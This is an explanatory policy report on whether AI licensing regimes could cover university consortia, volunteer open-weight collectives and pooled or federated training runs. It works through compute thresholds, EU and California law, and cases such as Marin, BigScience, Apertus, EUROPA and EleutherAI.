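# Academic groups, open-source collectives and decentralized training as AI developers that are hard to license

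## What a license requires of the developer who holds it

A developer license, in AI policy, is official permission that a named person or organization must hold before developing AI models above a stated level. The holder, or licensee, is responsible for breaches, and the authority that issues the license can set conditions, inspect the licensee, and suspend or revoke the license. An international agreement on advanced AI could require every member state to run such a licensing scheme. Companies would be easy to license because they have officers who can sign for them, assets to pay fines, and an address. But universities and public institutes also train models, in consortia. Volunteers build open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download and run), sometimes without registering an organization. Other projects train one model on computers that many independent contributors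 lend over the internet. In these cases it is hard to say who would hold the license, and the answer depends on what the license requires of its holder.

No international AI developer license exists as of December 2026. Existing rules are national or regional, and most concern disclosure. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, found no AI-specific registration regime in the United States, while China registers algorithms and chatbots. Hadfield would like a registry of the most advanced models. Their developers would tell the government, in confidence, how much computation and data went into a model, which tests they ran and what they know of its risks, but they would not have to meet any standard. Licensing goes further than recording who the developers are, because a licensing authority can refuse an applicant.

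European and Californian law require some AI developers to disclose information, but not to get a permit. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that under the European Union's AI Act, a developer that expects its model to cross a certain size must notify the Commission within two weeks. The developer does not need the Commission's consent to continue. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since August 2, 2026. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 delayed other parts of the Act but, according to the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, rolled back nothing already in force. California's SB 53, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires developers of the largest models to publish information about them and report serious incidents.

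The federal government has relied on persuasion. An executive order of June 2026 encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure 30 days of access before a release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump called "morally binding", as Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers of control: internal controls on models, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board of directors. All six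 signatories are companies, and a volunteer project without a board could not comply because the last layer requires one.

### How large a training run is

A license requirement needs a threshold at which it applies, and lawmakers have mostly defined that threshold by the amount of computation used in training. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and a training run's size is its total number of FLOP. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* likens that total to the distance a car has traveled rather than its speed. According to the article, regulators like this measure because a developer can estimate it before training, an outsider can verify it afterward, and large amounts cost millions of dollars, so a high threshold tends to spare small companies, academic institutions and individual researchers.

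For a language model the usual estimate is

C ≈ 6ND

where C is the total computation in FLOP, N is the number of active parameters (the adjustable numbers that the model uses on each piece of text) and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in training. The 6 comes from the two halves of each training step. Running the model forward on a token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working backward to find how each parameter should change takes about four more. In one of the European Commission's worked examples, a model with 3.8 billion parameters trains on 3.3 trillion tokens, and 6 × 3.8 billion × 3.3 trillion comes to about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

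The Commission gives the formula for "dense" models, which use all their parameters on every token. Many newer models use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, so N has to count only the active ones. A model with 100 billion parameters, of which 10 billion are active, needs about 6 × 10^23 FLOP to train on 10 trillion tokens. Using all 100 billion in the formula would overstate the training compute tenfold.

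Three thresholds matter most for the developers at issue here. The last column applies the formula to a dense model with 70 billion parameters.

| Training computation above | Law | What follows | Tokens needed at 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | EU | The Commission normally treats a model that generates language, or images or video from text, as a general-purpose AI model, with duties on documentation and copyright | about 240 billion |
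| 10^25 FLOP | EU | The law presumes systemic risk; the developer must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report incidents and secure it | about 24 trillion |
| 10^26 operations | California | The model is a "frontier model" and its developer a "frontier developer" | about 240 trillion |

The compute thresholds are less clear-cut than they appear. The Commission can classify a model below 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk on other grounds, so crossing the threshold is sufficient but not necessary, as *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* points out. California counts the compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. Because thresholds become outdated, SB 53 instructs the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by January 1, 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definitions.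 The department must consider, among other things, input from academics and the open-source community, and whether a person can determine before training begins that the law will apply.

### Five tests for a licensee

If a treaty forbade training above one of these thresholds without a license, the licensing authority would have to be able to identify each licensee. The licensee would have to control the training, be able to stop it, have assets or standing to lose, and exist for as long as its duties last. European and Californian law already contain duties that nobody could perform without meeting these five conditions.

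The simplest requirement is that the developer be identifiable. Under SB 53, a developer must publish a report before or when it releases a frontier model, giving its website and a way for a natural person to communicate with it. A developer outside the European Union must generally appoint a representative inside it before putting a model on the market there. Hadfield calls this legibility, a term from the anthropologist James Scott, and argues that a state cannot regulate what it cannot see. A pseudonym on a code repository does not meet the requirement, and a list of four hundred contributors meets it only if the authority can tell which of them to write to.

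Control means deciding what a joint project trains, with whose resources, and when the run starts and stops. The person or body that makes those decisions is the project's coordinator. The AI Act assumes that there is one, because it expects a provider, meaning the person or body that puts a model on the market under its own name, to know the total training compute in advance. The European Commission wants the estimate before the main training run begins, since planning and allocating computers happen earlier. To make the estimate, somebody has to know either the model's size and the number of tokens it will see, or how many chips will run, for how long and how fast. An organization that only lends its name to a run that others plan has an identity but does not control the run.

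A coordinator may decide how a training run begins but have no sure way to end it, so the power to stop a run needs to be tested separately. Hadfield describes suspending a model's registration as an off-switch that could rapidly halt its deployment, because commercial buyers would face penalties if they failed to check that a model was registered. A model still in training has no buyers, so stopping it requires someone who can stop the machines. A company can instruct its staff to do this in its own data center, but a coordinator using other people's machines may only be able to ask the owners to stop them.

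Licensing also depends on the licensee having something to lose. The Commission may fine a provider that fails to notify it, and SB 53 carries civil penalties, but fines only work on developers with money to pay them. The threat of losing standing can partly serve the same purpose. In professions such as law, medicine and securities brokerage, Hadfield notes, the state can use the loss of registration as a penalty, which hurts because the professional wants to keep practicing. The White House accord has no legal penalties, so it depends entirely on standing. A group that plans to train one model and then disband would have little reason to fear losing its license.

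A license holder needs people to carry out its duties after permission is granted, including discovering incidents and keeping records. The Commission treats a model's life as starting with the main pre-training run and continuing through its release and use, and the provider of a model with systemic risk must assess and reduce the risks throughout. In California, a frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. If the developer redacts the documents it publishes, it must keep the full versions for five years.

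An ordinary company will usually pass all five tests, but incorporation doesn't guarantee it. Incorporation gives a company legal personality, which means it can hold rights and duties, own property, and sue and be sued in its own name. This helps most with the tests of identity and duration. A shell company also has legal personality, but if it has no money, it has nothing to lose. A rich individual who trains a model on rented chips has none of a company's structure but might still pass every test except, in the long run, duration.

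### Holding a license and being liable without one

These tests bear on who can usefully hold a license, not on who breaks the law by training without one. In medicine, only people with the right qualifications can register as doctors, but the rule against unregistered practice applies to everyone. A ban on unlicensed training could work the same way. Even if a volunteer project had no body that the authority would accept as a licensee, members who took part in a training run above the threshold could still commit an offense.

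SB 53 is not a licensing law, but its central definition is an example of how a legislature can write a rule of this kind. A "frontier developer" is "a person who has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model", where the person has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations. A person gets this status without applying for it, and can have it from the first day of training if they intend to use that much computation. The definition does not mention companies, and revenue matters only for some heavier duties. Joint projects are harder to classify because the chapter does not define "person". "Initiated" fits a coordinator well enough, but when thousands of people each contribute a little computation, it is unclear whether all of them "trained" the model or none did.

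The AI Act also bases duties on what a developer does. A provider may be a "natural or legal person, public authority, agency or other body", and "other body" could include groups that are not companies. A provider gains little by failing to notify the Commission about a model that meets the test for systemic risk, because the Commission can designate the model anyway. The duties then apply from the moment the model met the test, rather than the date of the decision.

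So a developer can be hard to license and still be subject to the law, but the authority loses the relationship that a license creates. It can visit a licensee before a training run, set conditions, ask for changes halfway through and threaten to withdraw permission. Against an unlicensed group, it can only enforce the prohibition and its penalties. It must first find the run and then prove who took part, perhaps after the model is finished. If the group has published the weights, punishing its members will not recover the copies. For people who cannot qualify for a license, the scheme is a ban, so exemptions are more pressing for them than for any company.

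### The case for regulating large developers as entities

Both the license and the ban need a trigger, a fact that determines which developers they cover. A compute threshold uses a fact about the model. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) proposed entity-based regulation, which instead uses a fact about the developer, such as its size or yearly spending. They were writing about American statutes and took no position on how strict the duties should be. The range they describe runs from disclosure alone to site-specific operating licenses like those that nuclear power plants hold. Only some of the premises of their argument depend on the developer being a firm.

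Ball and Ramakrishnan first argue that rules triggered by a model's properties go out of date. In September 2024, the month California's governor vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill with a 10^26 threshold, OpenAI released o1, which owed its gains to reinforcement learning and to longer "thinking" at the time of use. A much smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, and it almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that training compute is hard even to define, since a developer must decide whether to count the computation that generated synthetic training data, or a run that failed and had to restart. They admit that such questions have answers, and the European Commission answered some of them eleven days after the paper appeared. Under its rules, computation spent on generating non-public training data counts, including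 for discarded samples, while evaluations and exploratory research do not. These answers weaken the objection about definitions, at least in the EU, but not the one about small, capable models. Neither objection depends on the developer being a firm, and a volunteer project could also train a small, capable model.

They argue that rules triggered by uses are no better. A model may acquire a tendency to deceive during training, and a rule about use would then apply too late and to users who cannot detect the problem. Such rules also apply very broadly. Under HB 1709, a Texas bill of 2025, a small business that advertised a job on social media might have had to write an impact assessment, because the platform's algorithm "decides" who sees the advertisement. These objections, too, apply whoever the developer is.

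The positive case assumes that much of the danger lies in how an organization behaves. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer that guards a powerful algorithmic secret badly, fails to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems, or combines two models in-house that would be less dangerous apart. These examples describe something like a firm, with staff to vet and secrets to keep. The premise partly applies to a project that publishes its code and weights. Such a project has fewer secrets to steal, but a malicious participant could sabotage it too, perhaps more easily, since nobody interviews the participants.

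A trigger based on spending is hard to apply when no single firm does the spending. Ball and Ramakrishnan put the cost of frontier systems at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars and the number of American developers at five to ten firms. Their sample trigger covers "an individual or entity" that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The spender need not be a company, but one spender has to exceed the threshold. If 10,000 contributors each put $150,000 worth of hardware and electricity into one run, they would spend $1.5 billion together, but each would be far below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan also mention "related entities acting in concert", which might justify adding the sums together, though a regulator would have to show that strangers who run the same software are related.

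Two further premises depend on the developer being a firm. The first is that frontier companies and their budgets change more slowly than models do, so legislators can keep up. A project that forms for one training run and then dissolves is no more stable than the model it makes. The second is that existing law can prevent evasion if a developer splits its spending among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that courts can pierce the corporate veil, which means holding owners responsible for what their company owes, and that banking regulators look for common control. They also expect evasion to be obvious among so few firms. Both legal doctrines start from a company and look for the people or the parent behind it, so they are of little use against a group that never had a company or a common owner.

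Ball and Ramakrishnan want a trigger high enough to exempt smaller developers, but they acknowledge the main difficulty, which is that dangerous capabilities might spread to models well behind the frontier. For the risks from such models, they write, "we do not have any very good answer". If a manageable number of firms were responsible, they suggest, a second entity-based scheme might cover them. Otherwise, they mention two options. One is strict limits on the use and possession of powerful models, which they regard as a serious risk to personal liberty and doubt would work without intensive coordination between states. The other is heavy spending to make critical infrastructure more resilient.

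Their objections to model-based triggers still apply when the developer is not a firm, but most of their reasons for preferring an entity-based trigger do not. A treaty meant to reach consortia, volunteers and pooled runs would probably have to keep the training run as its trigger and accept a threshold that needs regular revision. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider a similar, mixed design a sensible intermediate step. Under it, training a single model above 10^26 FLOP brings all of a developer's risky activities under regulation. SB 53, which California enacted less than three months after their paper appeared, resembles this design. The training run triggers the law, and the duties fall on whoever trained the model or initiated the training. Such a rule can cover a developer that has no accounts to inspect, but there must still be somebody who can carry out the duties.

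## University and public research consortia

A research consortium usually presents a licensing authority with too many possible licensees. Several bodies have legal personality, staff and an address, and each does part of what a company would do alone. One may employ the engineers while others hold the grant, own the computers or pay for them, and the model may be released under a name that belongs to no legal body. Unless the rules specify who must apply for the license, the members can choose the one with the least to lose, and they can blame each other after an accident. Consortia may also become more common. Interconnects' *The inevitable need for an open model consortium* predicts that companies will eventually fund a shared set of open models jointly, because no other arrangement can pay for near-frontier open models for long.

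Marin, a project that develops language models in full public view, divides these roles among several organizations. David Hall and Percy Liang created it at Stanford University in 2024. The nonprofit Open Athena now employs all the engineers who work on Marin full time, according to *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (Open Athena, 2026). The Jen-Hsun and Lori Huang Foundation, the charity of Nvidia's chief executive and his wife, donated the computing power for Marin's 2026 run. The chips were at CoreWeave, which rents out computing power.

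### How large the Marin run was

The 2026 model is a mixture of experts, a network divided into many parts, of which only a few work on each token. It has 535 billion parameters, but only 23 billion are active at a time, and it trained on 18 trillion tokens. The usual estimate gives

6 × 23 billion × 18 trillion ≈ 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP

While the run was under way, *535B大模型“直播”训练三个月* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, put the planned total at about 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP for 18.75 trillion tokens. The formula gives 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP for that many tokens, a difference well within the 30% margin of error that the European Commission allows developers.

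Marin's run used about 25 times the lower European threshold of 10^23 FLOP, a quarter of the 10^25 at which European law presumes systemic risk, and a fortieth of California's 10^26. A treaty that copied California's figure would not cover Marin, while one that copied the lower European figure would require a license for this run and some much smaller ones.

An official who mistakenly counted all 535 billion parameters instead of only the active ones would get 5.8 × 10^25 FLOP, almost six times the systemic-risk threshold.

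The Commission also accepts an estimate from hardware, which multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. Marin had 768 of Nvidia's GB200 chips and planned about 80 days of training. Each chip can do roughly 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision, so at full speed they would have done about 1.3 × 10^25 operations in that time. The actual total implies that they achieved around 19% of peak speed. Someone who knew only how many chips Marin was using, and for how long, could not have ruled out a run above 10^25 without that percentage, which the people doing the training had.

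Open Athena expected pretraining, the main stage of training, to end on December 1, 2026, but it ended on November 5, according to Dial (2026) in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*. The model still needs post-training, which turns it into a useful assistant. That computation also counts toward the legal totals, but it would have to be three times as large as pretraining to bring the model's total to 10^25 operations.

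The Commission changed the lower threshold it had first proposed because several of its reference models were below 10^23 FLOP and came from academic groups or research nonprofits that had trained them only for research. It thought such models unrepresentative of what the law should cover. Academic projects soon exceeded the new threshold. In June 2025 the team training Marin 32B consisted of one full-time research engineer and a few doctoral students, according to Google's *Training Marin 32B* (2025). *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer 2026) reports that a later Marin model, Snowball, used a tenth of the computation of Marin 32B, and Dial puts Snowball at about 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP. Marin 32B must therefore have taken around 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, twelve times the threshold.

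### Who could hold Marin's license

The table applies the five tests for a licensee to everyone who might plausibly hold a license for the 2026 run.

| Candidate | Part in the project | Identity | Control | Power to stop | Something to lose | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Athena | Employs the engineers, announced the gift, publishes recent models | Yes | Yes | Yes | Its standing; money depends on donors | While donors stay |
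| Stanford University | Founded the project, employs Liang | Yes | Not since the move | Unlikely | A great deal | Yes |
| Huang Foundation | Paid for the computing | Yes | No | Perhaps, through its contract | Yes | Probably |
| CoreWeave | Runs the machines | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| A project leader | Makes technical decisions | Yes | In part | While employed | A career | Until the next job |
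| The Marin community | Lent its name to earlier models | No | In part | No | Little | Uncertain |

Open Athena is the best candidate for coordinator, mainly because its staff made the decisions that define the role. According to Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, Larry Dial led the choice of architecture and wrote the final specification of the run, while Will Held found most of the data and ran the experiments that determined the mixture. Dial describes the team asking every week whether launching immediately or spending another week on efficiency would produce a better model by December. The launch went ahead even though Hall, the founder, was on vacation and then seriously ill in the weeks before it. The coordinator in 2026 was therefore the organization and no longer its founder, as a license would require if it is to outlast one person's job.

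Open Athena's main weakness as a potential licensee is its limited assets. Marin grew from one full-time employee to ten in its first year there, but it runs on gifts, so a large fine would come out of money donated for research. Its good standing probably matters more to it than its assets, because few donors would give computing time to a laboratory that was no longer allowed to use it.

Stanford has much more to lose, so a regulator might prefer it as the license holder. Many people still think of Marin as Stanford's. Kilaru and Hall (2025) introduced it in *Stanford’s Marin foundation model* as a project of the university's Center for Research on Foundation Models, and Huxiu was still calling it a Stanford project in August 2026, about a year after Marin had joined Open Athena. But a license in Stanford's name would make the university answer for engineers it does not employ and machines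 it does not rent. The research center could not hold the license itself, because it is part of the university and has no separate legal personality.

CoreWeave could have stopped the run faster than anyone else by cutting off the machines. But it did not choose the model or the data, and a license that made it responsible for both would treat a compute provider as a developer. Whether it should have duties suited to a compute provider is a separate question. The foundation was even further removed from the training. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Huang Foundation Donates $108M CoreWeave Compute for AI Research*, citing Reuters, describes a program that provides computing time to universities and nonprofits generally, so if funders had to hold the licenses, the foundation would have to supervise a series of unrelated projects.

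Licensing a person is also complicated, because people in this field have several affiliations at once. The speaker's biography for Liang's invited conference talk *Marin* (2026) lists a Stanford professorship, two companies that Liang co-founded, and the creation of Marin. An authority would have to establish which of these roles Liang had acted in and whether that role carried any power over the training run.

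The name on a finished model does not reliably identify its developer. Nvidia's page for the first Marin model, from 2025, lists the developer as "The Marin Project / Marin Community" and gives a Stanford email address as the contact. Marin released its 32B model under a community account, but Snowball came out in October 2026 under Open Athena's own account. An authority that looked only at the publisher would have recorded a change of developer partway through what the people doing the work considered one project.

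If a treaty had been in force in early 2025, the same tests would have led to a different licensee. Marin then had one full-time engineer, borrowed Google's chips and used Stanford's name, and Stanford would have been the only candidate with any prospect of lasting. A license for a research project therefore has to belong to a particular run or organization, and the project has to apply again when it moves.

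### Consortia that divide the work differently

More than a thousand researchers took part in BigScience, the collaboration that built the language model BLOOM in 2021 and 2022. The company Hugging Face coordinated them, but most worked for universities and companies that had no institutional role in the project. French public bodies granted the computing time on Jean Zay, a national research supercomputer near Paris. BLOOM has 176 billion parameters and trained on about 366 billion tokens, which comes to 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP.

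BigScience never became a legal body, and its organizers planned it as a workshop lasting about a year, so it would have failed the tests of legal identity and duration. It was still easier to license than it looks from the number of participants, most of whom worked on data, evaluation, ethics or documentation. A small engineering group, in which Hugging Face played a leading part, ran the training. That group and the operators of Jean Zay could have stopped the run without asking the other participants. Hugging Face still exists and could have kept the records.

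A consortium can be easier still to license when one member both employs researchers and runs the computer. ETH Zurich, its sister university EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released the open model Apertus in September 2025. The supercomputing center is a unit of ETH Zurich, so ETH Zurich by itself could probably pass all five tests. The larger version of Apertus has 70 billion parameters, and training it on 15 trillion tokens took about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. That is two and a half times the compute used for the Marin run and nearly two-thirds of the level at which European law presumes systemic risk.

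The EUROPA consortium, a more recent European case, consists of a company, Domyn, and two institutes of Fraunhofer, the German applied research organization. The institutes have no legal personality apart from Fraunhofer, so here too there are fewer possible licensees than named members. *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan* (Simpson, 2026) describes the consortium's work on JUPITER, a public supercomputer at the Jülich research center in Germany. The Frontier AI Grand Challenge, a European competition, selected EUROPA to build an open model with at least 400 billion parameters that covers all 24 official EU languages and complies with the AI Act.

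EUROPA's test model had 952 billion parameters, 32.8 billion of them active, and a group of 384 chips processed about 1,300 tokens per chip each second, or about 43 billion tokens a day in total. At that speed, a training run would pass 10^23 FLOP in about 12 days, but one group would need more than three years to reach 10^25. Twelve groups working together without loss of speed could reach it in about 100 days. A public consortium can therefore pass the higher threshold on this machine if whoever allocates its time gives one project that much.

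Those allocation decisions already work somewhat like a license. Hundreds of projects share JUPITER, and EUROPA had to describe what it would build before it got time on the machine. BigScience needed a grant of hours on Jean Zay. In both cases a public body saw the plan in advance and could have refused it. A treaty could require such bodies to check for a license or attach the license's conditions to the grant of time. That requirement would not have covered Marin in 2026, because a private foundation bought Marin's computing from a private company.

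Project Tapestry, a plan of the AI Alliance, would go furthest in dividing control. The Alliance is a nonprofit coalition of more than 200 organizations. According to its *Project Tapestry* (2026), institutions, industries and whole nations would train one shared model while keeping their data local. Each partner starts from the same copy of the model, trains it on local data and sends back the changes in its parameters. Software then merges these changes into a new shared copy, and the process repeats. Partners would keep operational control of their own machines, legal compliance and choice of data, and could adapt the shared model to their own purposes. The Alliance scheduled a founding workshop in Paris for May 2026 and said that the system was unfinished.

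### The European rule on consortia

The AI Act puts its duties on the provider. In its guidelines of July 2025, the Commission gives the example of a "collaborative or consortium" that has a model developed for it by different individuals or organizations and places it on the market. The Commission writes that "usually the coordinator of the collaborative or the consortium is the provider". Sometimes the group as a whole could be the provider instead, and regulators have to decide that case by case.

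In the guidelines' examples, a body that has a contractor develop a model and then places that model on the market is the provider, and the contractor is not. A developer that uploads its model to someone else's repository remains the provider. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them.

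The Commission does not define "coordinator", but the word already has a settled meaning in European research. The coordinator of an EU grant deals with the funding body on the partners' behalf and distributes the money to them. Charles University in Prague does this for OpenEuroLLM, a group of about 20 universities, companies and computing centers that began work on open models in 2025. A grant coordinator may also direct the training, but the administrative role doesn't require it. If regulators read "coordinator" in the grant sense, the provider could be an organization that holds all the paperwork but cannot halt the training run. The rule works better if "coordinator" means whoever controls the training.

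The consortium example is hardly needed for Marin's 2026 model. Open Athena's employees develop the model, and if Open Athena publishes it under its own name, as it did with Snowball, it is an ordinary provider. Marin 32B is a closer match. The model carried a community name, Google lent the chips, and the coordinator was either the founders or Stanford, depending on whether Hall and Liang acted for themselves or for their employer. The Commission's rule gives an authority a reason to ask in which capacity they acted, but it doesn't settle the question.

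One part of the definition could exempt a research group entirely. A developer places a model on the market only if it supplies the model "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not it charges. The Commission refers readers to its general guide to product law, under which a nonprofit can be engaged in commercial activity if it supplies things in a businesslike setting, but occasional supplies by charities or hobbyists normally do not count. A laboratory with ten staff and regular releases falls between the two. A treaty that licensed training would not have this gap, because it would apply to the training run, whatever happened to the model afterward.

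The rule is much harder to apply to Tapestry. If the AI Alliance released the shared model, it would be the natural coordinator and so, usually, the provider. It also seems to have a suitable legal body, since its *Leadership* page lists a research and education lab with 501(c)(3) status, the American tax category for charities. But the provider has to know the total computation. Suppose ten partners each contributed 2 × 10^24 FLOP. Each contribution would be a fifth of the systemic-risk threshold, but the model would be at twice the threshold, and the Alliance would have to notify the Commission. It could do so on time only if all ten partners had disclosed their plans.

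The provider must also publish a summary of the training data. Tapestry's software is designed to keep raw data at each partner's site, even if the partners agree to share it. The Alliance could therefore compile the summary only from the partners' reports, which it could not check against the data. An American university or a national laboratory might be trusted to report accurately, but an inspector would have little to examine if the license relied on unverified reports.

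The coordinator would also have only partial power to stop a run. Whoever operates the merging software could refuse to combine more updates, which would stop the shared model from improving. But each partner would still have the latest copy and its own machines, and could go on training alone or with a few others. The Commission expects partners that adapt the model to become providers of their own versions only in some cases, usually when the adaptation took more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For a shared model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, that would be almost 7 × 10^24 FLOP, more than was used to train Apertus. Most partners could therefore adapt the model a good deal before taking on any duties of their own.

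A membership agreement could fix much of this. The Alliance could require partners to report their computation, admit auditors and halt on instruction, and could exclude those that refused. That would make it a workable licensee but reduce the independence that is supposed to attract governments to Tapestry. If the partners insist on full control of their sites, each large one would need its own license, and the authority would have to add up their computation as if it were one run. Since the partners would be in several countries, somebody would also have to decide which authority does this.

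### Reactor and pathogen licenses at universities

Universities already do dangerous work under licenses, so academic institutions can, in general, be licensees. Reed College, a small college in Portland, Oregon, holds a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission license for a 250-kilowatt research reactor that students help to operate. The licensee is the college, not its reactor laboratory. Technical specifications that accompany research reactor licenses assign responsibility by position. A senior officer of the institution is responsible for the license, and a facility director under that officer is responsible for the reactor's operation. Anyone at the controls, including students, needs a federal operator license unless they are training under supervision. A licensed senior operator must be present or on call whenever the reactor runs.

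This arrangement is almost designed to pass the five tests. The college has an identity and will probably outlast everyone who works at the reactor, the director controls the work, and a qualified person can always shut the reactor down. The college cannot transfer the license to another body without the regulator's written consent, and a similar rule would have been useful when Marin moved. Congress made an allowance on assets by exempting nonprofit educational institutions from the liability insurance that commercial reactors must carry, and the federal government covers most of what they might owe after an accident. A treaty could treat a nonprofit such as Open Athena the same way, though governments would be insuring against harms that are much harder to estimate than those of a very small reactor.

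The American rules on dangerous pathogens place stricter requirements on individuals. A university that wants to work with an organism on the federal list of select agents, such as the bacterium that causes anthrax, must register as an entity and designate a Responsible Official. This official must have the authority to act for the university and be physically present at the site. The official and everyone with access to the organisms must pass a federal security check. The registration covers particular organisms at particular locations and lasts at most three years.

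In 2007, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention suspended all work with select agents under Texas A&M University's registration because the university had failed to report that a laboratory worker had been infected with *Brucella*. The suspension included projects unrelated to the infection, and the university paid $1 million in 2008 to settle. The strongest reason to license institutions rather than projects is that the risk of a suspension across all laboratories gives management and other researchers a reason to watch for carelessness in any one of them.

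An AI license could borrow the practice of naming both an institution and an official. For the 2026 Marin run, it would have named Open Athena and one employee with the authority and technical access to end the training. Technical access matters because Marin's software is designed to keep a run going. Hall reports that the system recovers automatically from hardware failures and that the team did not need pagers for its on-call staff. If an official switched off a few machines, the run might simply resume, so the official would need control of the scheduler, the program that assigns work to the machines.

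Reactor and pathogen licenses also depend on a fixed place, which AI training doesn't always have. An inspector can visit Reed's reactor, and a pathogen registration lists the rooms. Partway through training Marin 32B, the team moved from chips that Google could reclaim at any moment to a more stable set. For the 2026 run, Marin moved its whole system from Google's chips to Nvidia's at CoreWeave, and its scheduler can use computers anywhere in the world. A license could require the holder to report every site in advance and every change of site. But the Responsible Official could not be present at all of them, and visiting a rented data center would add little because the team makes its decisions over a network.

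Regulators can also control physical materials more easily than model weights. A reactor needs fuel, which few suppliers can provide and inspectors can count. If a college loses its reactor license, the government can secure the fuel on its premises. Pathogens are more like weights because they can be copied, but copying them takes a laboratory and some skill, and the authorities can have known stocks destroyed or moved. Anyone with enough storage can copy a model's weights. Marin publishes its code, data recipe and checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). If an authority suspended Open Athena's license during a training run, another group with enough chips could continue from the last public checkpoint. The authority could forbid the release of checkpoints until a run had passed inspection, but Marin would then have to give up much of the openness it was founded to provide.

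## Volunteer projects that release open-weight models

A volunteer collective lacks most of what makes a university consortium traceable. Its participants have no employment contracts, so nobody can order them to finish a task. It has no budget of its own and trains models on computers that others lend or pay for. Its membership is not fixed, and participants might disagree about who belongs.

EleutherAI, which trained some of the first large language models that anyone could download, once fitted this description completely. Phang, Bradley and colleagues explain in *EleutherAI* (2022) that the group consisted of a server on Discord, a chat service. Anyone could join, and people were members if they called themselves members. Several companies, including CoreWeave, gave money or computing time.

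To find a licensee in such a group, an authority would have to sort the participants by role. A contributor supplies code, data, ratings or computing time. A maintainer, usually one of the project's coordinators, decides which contributions the project uses and, when the project is a model, what to train and when. A steward is an organization that supports the project long-term, for instance by holding its money or hosting its work, even if it makes none of the decisions.

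Few people usually control the training in these projects. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025), which draws on interviews with 17 developers from 14 open model projects, reports that a core group ran the training even in projects with thousands of participants. SpeakLeash, a Polish foundation, has about 100 active and 3,500 passive members on Discord, but its founders make the important decisions about training its Bielik models. Its volunteers build tools for collecting data and have submitted more than 60,000 survey responses about toxic text. In BigScience, Hugging Face's chief scientific officer had the final say. An authority could therefore expect to look for only a handful of people, but they may be private individuals who can abandon the project at any time.

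### How EleutherAI and LAION acquired a legal form

Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao started EleutherAI in July 2020 to reproduce GPT-3, whose weights OpenAI had kept private. EleutherAI's largest model from its volunteer years, GPT-NeoX-20B, came out in February 2022. It has 20 billion parameters, and training it on roughly 470 billion tokens took about 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP, a little over half the lower European threshold.

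According to Phang and colleagues, some volunteers lost interest in a project after an enthusiastic start, and others delivered their work late or not at all. This unreliability would be a bigger problem under a license, because somebody would have to be available to report incidents within days.

EleutherAI incorporated as a nonprofit research institute in early 2023, to be funded by donations and grants. The announcement, *The View from 30,000 Feet*, gives a practical reason: most contributors could not keep doing advanced research on top of a forty-hour job. By then, more than twenty regular contributors were working on research full time. The announcement does not mention liability. It also includes a farewell from Leahy, who was leaving the leadership with Black and handing "full control and responsibility" to friends. If an authority had licensed Leahy personally, it might have learned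 of the change from this blog post.

EleutherAI now has 15 full- and part-time staff and about a dozen regular volunteers and outside collaborators, and there is still little distinction between them on its Discord server. Incorporation created an organization that could hold a license but did not much change how people work together, so the institute would be responsible for some people it cannot instruct.

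LAION makes datasets rather than large language models, but its history is relevant because its legal form was challenged in court. Its datasets list image links and captions, which developers used to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. The founders met on July 7, 2021, to set up an association. Their first attempt to register it failed on formal grounds, and it was not registered until February 2022, as Hahn reported in *Stock photographer sues AI association LAION*. By then it had finished LAION-400M, a list of 400 million images. The account of the failed attempt comes from one of the founders, and Heise, which published the article, disclosed that its lawyer's firm represented LAION.

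The German registered association (the "e.V." in LAION's full name) is a cheap legal form that sports clubs and choirs also use. Registering one normally requires seven members, written statutes and a board that can act for it. LAION's motives for registering are less clear than EleutherAI's for incorporating. Money may have played a part, since the company Stability AI later gave LAION a small donation and computing power. But LAION did not need to register to get nonprofit status, because the Hamburg tax office had already confirmed that status.

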